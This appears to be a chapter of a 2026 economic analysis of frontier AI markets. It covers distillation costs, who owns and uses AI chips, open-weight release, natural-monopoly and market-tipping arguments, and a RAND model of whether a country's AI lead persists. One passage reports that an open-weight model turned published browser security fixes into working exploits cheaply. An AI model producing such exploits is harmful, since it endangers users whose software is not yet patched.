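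The US government's export controls on advanced chips affect distillation only indirectly. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the controls, but also that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so the controls still limit it. The second claim is weaker for the distillation step itself. Training a model with R1's 37 billion active weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, at six operations per weight for each token. That is less than 1% of the compute Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. Chip controls have more effect on other steps, such as training the starting model, reinforcement learning and serving the finished model.

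### Independent rediscovery

A rival can also work out a method without access to the model. Knowing that something is possible helps a lot, because the rival can put effort into one approach instead of many. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less training compute.

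A rival that rediscovers a method can use it without stopping the leader from using it, but it still lacks the leader's weights. It has to pay for its own training run, and Epoch AI points out that if this takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. The rival also has to pay for experiments. MiniMax and the Chinese lab Zhipu (also called Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they can't just follow a recipe. Secrecy slows rivals down, but ideas still spread when researchers change jobs and talk to each other. Leading labs also learn from their followers, especially those that publish their work.

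Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. For a rough estimate of the lag such a gap would produce, suppose the compute used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figures, and better methods triple its effect each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed. A lab with the same methods but a tenth of the training compute would be about 11 months behind. If distillation cut its compute needs to a third, the lag would fall to about five and a half months, which is within the range of the measured lags. The match could be a coincidence, because the tenfold gap is in total compute spending, not training compute. But the calculation shows that a short lag doesn't require equal resources.

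Short lags don't prove copying either. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, went on sale only 52 days after it. According to Maier, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3 and mainly changed the later training. Moonshot had probably done much of the work before it could see Claude Fable 5.1.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Anyone who gets the weights by any of these routes still needs chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies that develop leading models often rent chips, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts as belonging to the cloud company. By that count, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use.

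Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity each of five leading labs used in December 2025. The last column compares these figures with the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running then.

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
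| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 22% of that capacity. The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers totals as low as 12 million, which would raise the three companies' share to 30%. Adding this share to the cloud companies' 71% would count many chips twice.

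The world's stock of chips has grown a lot since then. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 more than 60 of the largest sites, running or under construction, had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a world total of around 44 million, or somewhat less if the 12 million includes unfinished sites. Only three of the top 60 were in China.

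Epoch AI expects the leading labs' share of the world's computing capacity to rise. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. They can also rent capacity from rivals. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

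### The same weights with a hundredth of the chips

Suppose two organisations hold Kimi K3's weights. One has 1.2 million H100s, roughly Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, and the other has 12,000. Both run the model on all their chips, grouped into the 30-chip machines from the earlier cost example. Each machine has room for 21 copies.

| Chips | Machines | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200,000 | 40,000 | 840,000 |
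| 12,000 | 400 | 8,400 |
| 12 | None | None |

The larger organisation's copies do as much work in one day as the smaller one's do in 100. To catch up, the smaller one would have to buy 1,188,000 more chips, for $47.5 billion at $40,000 each. Even at the $15,000 that Dean projects for 2027, they would cost $17.8 billion, not including buildings and power. An organisation with only 12 chips can't run even one copy this way, because the weights alone fill 20 chips. Newer models don't make this easier, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

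The smaller organisation could run about ten times as many copies by switching to a distilled model that needs a tenth of the memory and computation, but each copy would be less capable. Li found that chips' capacity to run agents has grown faster than their raw arithmetic performance, so an organisation limited to older chips may run fewer copies than one would estimate from its total in H100-equivalents.

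If two organisations have the same model files but one can run 100 times as many copies, its advantage in research would be large but less than a hundredfold. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, 100 times as many copies and 100 times as many chips for experiments make software progress about 16 times as fast, because the copies partly duplicate each other's work.

### For and against open release

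Supporters of open release first argue that it makes AI cheaper and more widely used. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian says that models costing up to 50 times less can be good enough for many routine tasks. Several companies can host the same open model, which also puts pressure on closed models' prices. Grogan's *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that a government holding the weights doesn't depend on a supplier that might change its terms or go bankrupt. This is true of the version the government already has, but the government would still need chips, and somebody to train the next version.

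Opponents of releasing model weights object that the developer loses control over how the model is used. It can close a customer's account, but it can't recall a downloaded file or see what people do with it, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has already turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

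At that price, a shortage of chips doesn't prevent attacks. As in Ord's argument about stolen weights, high running costs deter a company that wants to replace 100,000 workers, but not an attacker who needs only a few exploits. Open release therefore gives far more people the means to do harm on a small budget than the means to run AI labour on a large scale.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a delay helps. If open models trail by six months in hacking, defenders have about six months to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before anyone can run an equally capable model unsupervised. That helps little if organisations take longer than six months to install the fixes. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which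 rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. Results on general benchmarks can't disprove a claim about hacking, but AISI's estimate of four to seven months and Epoch AI's of six to seven both suggest that the gap was closer to the low end of Amodei's range.

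## Judging whether one company will take the market

Several companies sell capable models today, and followers with less money stay only months behind. That could change if the leader gained such a large advantage in costs or revenue that nobody else could pay to develop the next model. The last company at the frontier would then set the price of AI labour. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether the market can support more than one developer.

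### The natural-monopoly test

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more. The usual test is whether average cost keeps falling across the whole range of demand. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, give the exact condition, where *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing *Q*:

*C*(*Q*<sub>1</sub> + *Q*<sub>2</sub>) < *C*(*Q*<sub>1</sub>) + *C*(*Q*<sub>2</sub>)

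Falling average cost guarantees this, but the condition can also hold if average cost rises slightly near the end of the range.

On the earlier cost sheet, AI passes the test at any volume. Two companies with equally good models pay for development twice, while their combined running costs equal those of one company serving the same demand. Goldstein and Salib give a ping-pong ball factory as a counterexample. Once the factory is at capacity, a second company may be able to build the next one for less than the first company could. Model weights, by contrast, are nonrival, so many chips can run copies of the same model at once. A developer whose chips are all busy needs only more chips, while a newcomer also needs a model.

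The test doesn't measure how much a second developer adds to the total cost, though. In the earlier example, where development costs $5 billion and running the model costs $2 per million tokens, a second developer adds 71% to the total bill at 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, 20% at 10<sup>16</sup> and 2.4% at 10<sup>17</sup>. The share falls as usage grows, which is Goldstein and Salib's main point about fixed costs. They compare perhaps $1 billion for training GPT-5 with about $5 billion for running OpenAI's models and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. But the $1 billion leaves out experiments and failed runs, which a rival also has to pay for.

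The percentages fall with volume only if developers keep spending $5 billion on training as the market grows. They have a reason to spend more, because extra training makes every copy cheaper to run. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, output is proportional to *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *I* is inference compute and *T* is training compute. The least compute needed to produce an output of *Q* is then proportional to *Q*<sup>1/(1+*c*)</sup>. Two companies that each serve half the market therefore need, in total, 2<sup>*c*/(1+*c*)</sup> times as much compute as one company serving all of it. That is 26% more if *c* is 0.5, 41% more if it is 1 and 52% more if it is 1.5, however large the market becomes.

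A 41% handicap would drive a challenger out of the market if every firm used the same methods. But if better methods triple the effect of compute each year, a four-month lead in methods makes up the difference.

### Why an expensive first copy does not settle the matter

Software, films and databases have had expensive first copies for decades, and many of their markets have several sellers. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian explained how in *Information Rules* (1999). In one of their examples, telephone directories on compact disc first sold for $10,000 a copy, but the price fell to around $20 after competitors compiled their own. They advised sellers to avoid offering the same thing as everyone else, to charge according to what the product is worth to the buyer, and to sell several versions at different prices.

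AI companies do this too. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, according to Sacra. Some of the price difference probably reflects higher running costs, so it doesn't measure market power.

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why some markets stay concentrated as they grow. In a standard model, buyers spend a total of *S*, and *n* equal companies compete by choosing how much capacity to offer. Each company earns *S*/*n*² before paying its development cost *F*. Companies enter as long as they can recover *F*, so the market supports about √(*S*/*F*) companies.

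If buyers spend $10 billion and development costs each company $100 million, the market has room for 10 companies. If spending grows to $100 billion and the development cost stays the same, it has room for 31. But if buyers reward quality, companies will compete by spending the extra revenue on development. If each spends $1 billion, the market again has room for only 10 companies, and if each spends $25 billion, it has room for two. Sutton's argument implies that a group of large firms will last, but not necessarily that one firm will take the whole market.

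Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled each year, which reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. The market is also growing, and they don't know whether it or compute spending will grow faster. In the formula, the number of companies falls by about 18% a year if development costs triple and revenue only doubles, but rises if revenue more than triples. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, but some of the increase probably came from rivals, so the market as a whole grew more slowly.

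### Two companies in one market

Suppose companies A and B each spend $5 billion on a model that costs $2 per million tokens to run. Buyers want 10<sup>16</sup> tokens in total. Whether one company takes the market depends on how much buyers care which model they get.

| Case | A's price | B's price | A's share of sales | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models, no loyalty | $2.00 | $2.00 | Any | −$5 billion | −$5 billion |
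| A's model is better, no loyalty | Just under $3.50 | $2.00 | All | $10 billion | −$5 billion |
| Equal models, loyal customers | $3.50 | $3.50 | Half | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| A's model is better, loyal customers | $4.00 | $3.00 | Two-thirds | $8.3 billion | −$1.7 billion |

If the two models are equally good and customers have no loyalty, either company can take every customer by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls until both charge $2. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Neither company recovers any of its development spending, however they divide the sales.

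If A's model is worth $1.50 more per million tokens to every buyer, A can charge almost that much more and still make every sale. A recovers its $5 billion as long as its model is worth at least 50 cents more per million tokens.

In the cases with loyalty, buyers range evenly from those who would pay $1.50 more for A's model to those who would pay $1.50 more for B's, if the two were equally good. They may have these preferences because of habit, the cost of switching, or because the models do different things well. Cutting the price now wins only some of the other company's customers, so both keep a margin. Each would break even if the strongest preferences were worth $1 instead of $1.50. In the last row, A's model is worth an extra $1.50 to every buyer on top of these preferences, and B keeps a third of the sales but loses money.

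A company that loses money on one model may still train another. Most of a model's revenue can come within about six months, so the companies soon compete again. B's investors may accept a $1.7 billion loss if they expect B to have the better model next time. If B leaves, A can raise its price, and this may not attract a newcomer, because a newcomer would expect the price to fall again as soon as it entered the market.

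### The case for concentration and the replies

Korinek and Vipra's main worry is "tipping", in which many firms compete at a loss until most give up and the survivors start earning monopoly profits. They think this happened with digital platforms and could happen with AI models.

Large fixed costs are the first of these. Goldstein and Salib reply that followers can train a nearly equal model cheaply a few months later, because the cost of training to a given level halves every eight months and large increases in compute bring only modest gains in performance. But frontier spending also triples each year, so matching the frontier of six months ago would cost about a third as much as training today's frontier model, and matching the frontier of a year ago would cost about an eighth. Waiting six months therefore doesn't make training cheap on its own, though distillation could lower both figures.

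Followers also miss a lot of revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so a follower six months behind might be able to compete with an equal product for only about a fifth of the leader's sales. That share could be larger, since some customers move to the newest model without needing it. The follower's low price also limits what the leader can charge those customers.

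Korinek and Vipra also expect large savings from scope, since one model can edit text, find errors in code and give health advice, and so spread its development cost over many industries. Goldstein and Salib answer that customers want different things. One model may write better code and another may have a more agreeable manner, and some people pay for both. This reply is stronger for chatbots than for copied labour, because a company that buys a million finished tasks and can test each result has little reason to care about the model's manner.

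The papers differ less about user data than their conclusions suggest. More users can supply more training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib consider this data almost irrelevant now that developers improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data isn't the main source of improvement and that network effects are much weaker than on social media. That could change if copies start learning from the jobs they do, because the company with the most copies at work would then collect the most experience.

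Korinek and Vipra's strongest argument, which is specific to AI, is that a laboratory with better internal models can build the next model faster. Its lead may therefore compound if the returns to research are above one, as in a software intelligence explosion. Fast followers would limit such a lead only if their own research sped up too.

Both papers note that the markets for chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models, but Goldstein and Salib analyse only models. Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company could favour its own model or cut off a rival's computing capacity. Google now invests in Anthropic, is one of its largest suppliers and competes with it directly. It also earns money from Anthropic's growth, because Anthropic has committed to buy at least $121.3 billion of hosting from it. Cutting off Anthropic's supply would put that income at risk. Amazon,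 Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, so no cloud company has it exclusively.

In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that concentration comes from scaling itself, because each advance requires more capital, data and infrastructure, which favours firms that already have them. This describes the supply of computing capacity well, but it is less convincing for models, where the companies with the most infrastructure have not always led.

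To show what a competitive future might look like, Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies with $10 trillion in revenue each by 2045, in a world economy of $672 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each earns $100 billion. But in the essay the companies also charge little more than it costs to run their models. If the 1% is what remains after running costs alone, it has to pay for every new model, although developers today may spend a third to a half of their compute on training. If the 1% remains after development costs too, prices must be well above running costs, so the companies must have some market power. Elsewhere in the essay, Goldstein and Salib argue that modest market power helps pay for innovation.

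### What scarce chips change

The two-company example assumes that either company could serve the whole market. Suppose instead that all the available chips can produce only half of the 10<sup>16</sup> tokens, and that the last buyer they can serve would pay $6 per million. The price rises to $6 even if the models are identical. Neither company gains by cutting its price, because it has no spare chips to serve more customers. The price of AI labour then depends on its value to users rather than its running cost.

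The extra $4 per million tokens comes to $20 billion, and contracts determine who receives it. A developer that rented its chips for several years at the old price keeps the extra money until the contract ends. If it rents by the month, the cloud company can raise the rent. If cloud companies are bidding against each other for new chips, part of the money goes to the makers of chips and memory. Scarcity can therefore make AI labour very profitable even if model developers keep little of the profit.

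Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show part of this happening. An operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to short-term compute. But the quarter also included about $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Compute's share of revenue is a better measure of the effect of scarcity. If that share had stayed at its second-quarter level, the company would have paid about $1.7 billion less for compute.

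A chip shortage also keeps weaker developers in business, because the leader can't take all of their customers without enough chips to serve them. A market with several sellers during a shortage may therefore still go to one company when the shortage ends.

Long contracts could make that moment harsher. Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity now total about $895 billion, according to Sacra, with $69.8 billion due within a year. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted $630 billion in an earlier version of the filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of it. If demand fell short, a company with such contracts would still have to pay for the chips, so it would gain from almost any sale. In the earlier cost example, electricity is only about a tenth of the hourly cost of a chip, so a price war could push prices far below the full running cost. The companies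 with the most cash would be most likely to survive it.

A monopolist could keep prices high without any shortage. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a single supplier that charges businesses a fee for each unit of AI work and a fixed fee for access. The supplier usually sets the unit fee as high as it can without businesses going back to employing people. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. A fall in the price per token is therefore weak evidence of competition unless subscriptions, minimum purchases and other fixed charges are also falling.

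### The market in 2025 and 2026

Prices have kept falling. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3.5% of the third quarter's total. On the day Anthropic made its filing public, OpenAI halved the price of a new model, according to a headline in Yicai, a Chinese business newspaper.

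Margins have moved away from the Bertrand case. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra reported that leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was about 0.7 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, but by the second quarter of 2026 the ratio had risen to 2.08. Even if all of the second quarter's compute had served customers, 52% of revenue would have remained after paying for it. PitchBook (2026) had estimated a gross margin of about 44% for that quarter, so its estimate was either too low or included other costs.

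Most of that remainder pays for staff, new models and other expenses. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and non-cash donations, was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. These figures fit the case of two companies with loyal customers better than a price war or a monopoly, but they don't prove it, because a chip shortage can also raise margins.

The company's much larger headline losses do not show how much competition it faces. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports a loss of $42 billion for 2025, but $34 billion of it was an accounting charge. Most of the company's $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares.

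Anthropic has probably overtaken OpenAI in revenue, though OpenAI still has far more direct consumers. In 2023, OpenAI's own products took 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft products that used its models took another 30%. Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 report that put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $25 billion, with Anthropic narrowing the gap. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May, according to Fortune (2026), and Sacra estimates $80 billion for the end of October. These figures can't give exact market shares because, as Futurum Group warns in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Anthropic's accounting for sales through partners inflates its revenue compared with some rivals'.

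Anthropic's lead may not last either. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said it could be "fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company lost ground to OpenAI because customers disliked some of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were impressive. Sacra reports that businesses often use both companies and move work between them after each new release. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling a competing product.

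Newcomers have reached the frontier, but only with a lot of money. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI, founded in March 2023, had one of the three highest-rated models 17 months later. In September 2023 they had described a market with one clear leader, but by November 2024 they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. Over the same period, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, and two other smaller developers made similar deals, Adept with Amazon and Character.ai with Google. More recently, xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic. xAI may have had spare capacity, but a developer that earns more by renting out its chips than by running its own models has less reason to train another one.

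So far, the evidence favours a small group of competing leaders over a single winner. But it comes from a period of rapid growth and scarce chips, both of which make it easier for several companies to survive.

### Signs that the market is tipping

No single sign is enough, because each could have another cause.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's quality gap grows with each release | The leaders keep overtaking each other | A rival's release is late |
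| Prices stop falling when running costs fall | OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices | Chips are scarce |
| Customers stop moving between suppliers | Many use both OpenAI and Anthropic | Switching has become more expensive |
| Developers leave and nobody replaces them | Open-weight developers keep entering, but few companies reach the frontier | Investors have less money |
| One company reserves most new chips | Anthropic has very large commitments, but so do its rivals | It expects demand to grow |
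| The best models stay inside the company | Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1 but sells Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model | Safety tests are unfinished |

A company that keeps its best model for internal use gives up revenue, so it would do this for long only if the model were worth more to its own research than to customers. Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop would create that situation. The company's released models would then fall behind its internal ones, and market shares would be a poor guide to who was ahead. A forecaster could track the share of compute that goes to internal agents and the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

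According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to use this feedback loop, in which AI improves AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Yicai reports that Anthropic warns in its amended filing that its models may soon double the pace of progress from its 2018–2024 level. The company has not concluded that any existing model has done so, but it is still assessing the data.

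Doubling the speed of one company's progress would not by itself give it the market. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and its progress doubles in speed. If the follower never speeds up, the gap after one year is 16 months of progress at the old rate. If the follower's progress also doubles in speed four months after the leader's, the gap grows to eight months of progress at the old rate and then stops growing. At the new speed, the follower is still only four months behind. The risk that one company takes the market therefore depends less on the leader's speed than on whether followers can get the same acceleration.

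Whether one company is likely to take the market affects when governments should act. Korinek and Vipra suggest making leading companies share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. This would help followers keep up but could also spread dangerous abilities. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, and especially oppose regulating AI companies like utilities, because competition is producing rapid improvement. Waiting is reasonable while companies keep overtaking one another. But if one company's lead grew by a year every year, a two-year antitrust case would probably end too late to restore competition.

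## Judging whether a country's lead will last

A company that learns a rival's methods can usually rent chips in its own country and catch up, but a country that learns them just as quickly may still be short of chips. Knowledge is nonrival, so it leaks and lets followers catch up, but a leading country that earns more from AI can pull further ahead by buying more hardware, which is rival, and running more copies.

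Leaks alone may not be enough to keep a follower close to the leader when progress is fast. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives an equation for a country that imports AI and closes its distance from the world frontier at a steady rate *d*. If the frontier grows at rate *g*, the follower settles at *d*/(*d* + *g*) of the frontier's level. With a *d* of 0.5 a year and frontier growth of 10% a year, the follower has 83% of the leader's technology and is 22 months behind. If the frontier grows 100% a year instead, the follower has only 33% of the leader's technology, even though its lag is shorter, at 13 months.

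### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, combines both forces in a model of two blocs, each a country or an alliance. The leader can be ahead in technology, deployment (AI labour used per person), AI hardware and other capital, such as buildings and machines. The model measures each gap as a difference in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

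Let *x*, *z*, *h* and *k* be the gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and other capital, and *y* the gap in income per person. Once any head start has faded, the equations are

d*x*/d*t* = λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ<sub>z</sub>*z* − τ max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = μ*y* + λ<sub>h</sub>*h*

*y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*)

The three λs describe how each gap changes by itself. They are negative when followers catch up, but λ<sub>x</sub> is positive if a lead in AI speeds up the leader's own research, as in a software intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If deployment outruns hardware, τ slows deployment, and *h* replaces *z* in the income equation.

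Investors can match capital to productivity immediately, in which case *y* is *x* + *z*. Capital can also catch up slowly, through saving. If 10% of capital wears out each year, closing half the gap this way takes about ten years.

These choices give four cases. The table shows when a small lead grows instead of fading.

| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub> | βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ) |
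| Slow capital | The same, but income diverges more slowly | The same inequality is sufficient, though delays can cause divergence in other ways |

When there is enough hardware, a country's lead grows if learning and deployment reinforce each other faster than followers catch up. When hardware is short, whether the lead grows depends on how fast the leader's income lets it buy more. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader that is rich enough to outspend the other bloc.

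Sytsma calls a lead that reinforces itself in this way a decisive economic advantage. Even a small lead can be decisive if the gaps reinforce each other strongly enough, and a large lead can still be temporary.

### A lead that fades and a lead that grows

Sytsma illustrates the model with sets of values for different possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much and followers catch up quickly. In the "development flywheel", followers also catch up quickly and research doesn't speed up further research, but using AI and improving it strongly reinforce each other.

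| | λ<sub>x</sub>, λ<sub>z</sub>, λ<sub>h</sub> | β | ρ | μ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 each | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 each | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose capital adjusts quickly and the leader starts 28% ahead in each of technology, deployment and hardware (a gap of 0.25), which is roughly what Sytsma's six-month head start provides. The leader then has 1.65 times the follower's income. Hardware runs short almost at once in both futures, so the second inequality applies.

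For the scaling wall, βμ is 0.0005 and λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ) is 0.06, so the lead fades. For the flywheel, the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02, so it grows. Solving the equations gives these income ratios:

| Year | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 22 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.8 million |

The flywheel reaches a 100-fold gap after about 12.6 years. With unlimited hardware it would take about three years, so the hardware shortage delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it. The lead would fade only if followers closed the technology gap at a rate of more than 0.9 a year instead of 0.2.

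The 1.8 million figure should be treated with caution because, in these equations, the gap between the logarithms of the incomes grows exponentially, which makes the ratio between the incomes grow even faster. The model is more useful for predicting whether a gap will widen or narrow than for predicting its size.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most values at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. A run counted as an extreme case if the leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. A 50-fold threshold gives similar results.

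On average, 21% of runs converged, 28% diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, and 51% reached one. A longer head start made 100-fold gaps more common, from 46% of runs at three months to 62% at 24 months with fast capital, but barely changed the share that converged. The runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap had an average income ratio of only 1.3 after 20 years, so a lead that counts as decisive in this model can still be modest.

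The 51% depends heavily on one choice. Sytsma drew λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs included a self-reinforcing lead in research from the start. Within the ranges used, every such run diverges. The published totals allow a rough split:

| Outcome | Research lead feeds on itself (about 2,500 runs) | It does not (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Converged | None | 56% |
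| Diverged, below 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
| Reached 100-fold | 78% | 5% |

A forecaster who gives a self-reinforcing research lead a 10% chance, and accepts the other ranges, should therefore give a 100-fold gap a chance of about 13%.

The top of the range for λ<sub>x</sub> is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain. Under these assumptions, automated research adds about 0.5 a year to the technology gap. But λ<sub>x</sub> multiplies the existing gap, so a value of 0.5 adds 0.5 a year only when the gap is 1. When the gap is larger, the lead grows faster than the estimate supports.

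How quickly a lead grows also depends on its cause. According to Sytsma's summary of the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with a self-reinforcing research lead and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest cases with such a lead took three years. Nearly all the slower cases came from reinvesting income in hardware. Only two came from the flywheel alone, because hardware shortages usually limit the growth of deployment.

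### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma then tested what a follower could do in the runs where the income gap had reached 100-fold. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell and use its AI. The table shows the share of these extreme gaps that each policy prevented when it began at a fivefold gap.

| Policy | Strength | Research lead feeds on itself | It does not |
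|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Starting strong denial early, while the gap was still small, raised its success rate against a self-reinforcing research lead from 12% to about 25%. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than strength, but this is too general, because in the last column strong denial still works at a fivefold gap and weak denial mostly fails. That column is also based on only about 80 runs.

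The policies do poorly against a research lead partly because they are small. Even strong denial lowers λ<sub>x</sub> by only 0.06, so if it starts at 0.3 it stays positive. These particular packages usually fail in the test, but a follower able to cut off most of the leader's chips might do better.

American controls on chip exports work in the opposite direction, since the leader uses them against a follower. A forecaster assessing these controls has to ask whether a leader can stop others from catching up.

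### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how AI could widen a country's economic lead. If AI makes each economy's growth rate rise with its output, the larger of two economies grows faster and its share of their combined output keeps rising. Their relative size would stay the same if both grew at the same constant rate.

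In Davidson's equation, output after *t* years is *Y*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*), where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is initial output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one of two blocs starts with 60% of world output, and *k* is set so that this bloc's output would become infinite in year 30. Its share rises to 71% in year 20 and 94% in year 29, even though both blocs have the same technology.

Because countries trade, a lead has to be judged between trading blocs. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other countries would outgrow it if they all traded freely with each other. For its lead to last, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States above half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The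 eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times 25% is 200%.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, but Davidson argues that a leader could accept a temporary loss of output from ending trade. If every country lost two-thirds of its output, the leader's share of world output would stay the same. But if a leader with 60% lost two-thirds of its output and the rest of the world lost only one-third, the leader's share would fall to 43%, and the others would then outgrow it.

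Members of a winning bloc might also fear that some of their partners would later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the other 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could prevent a split.

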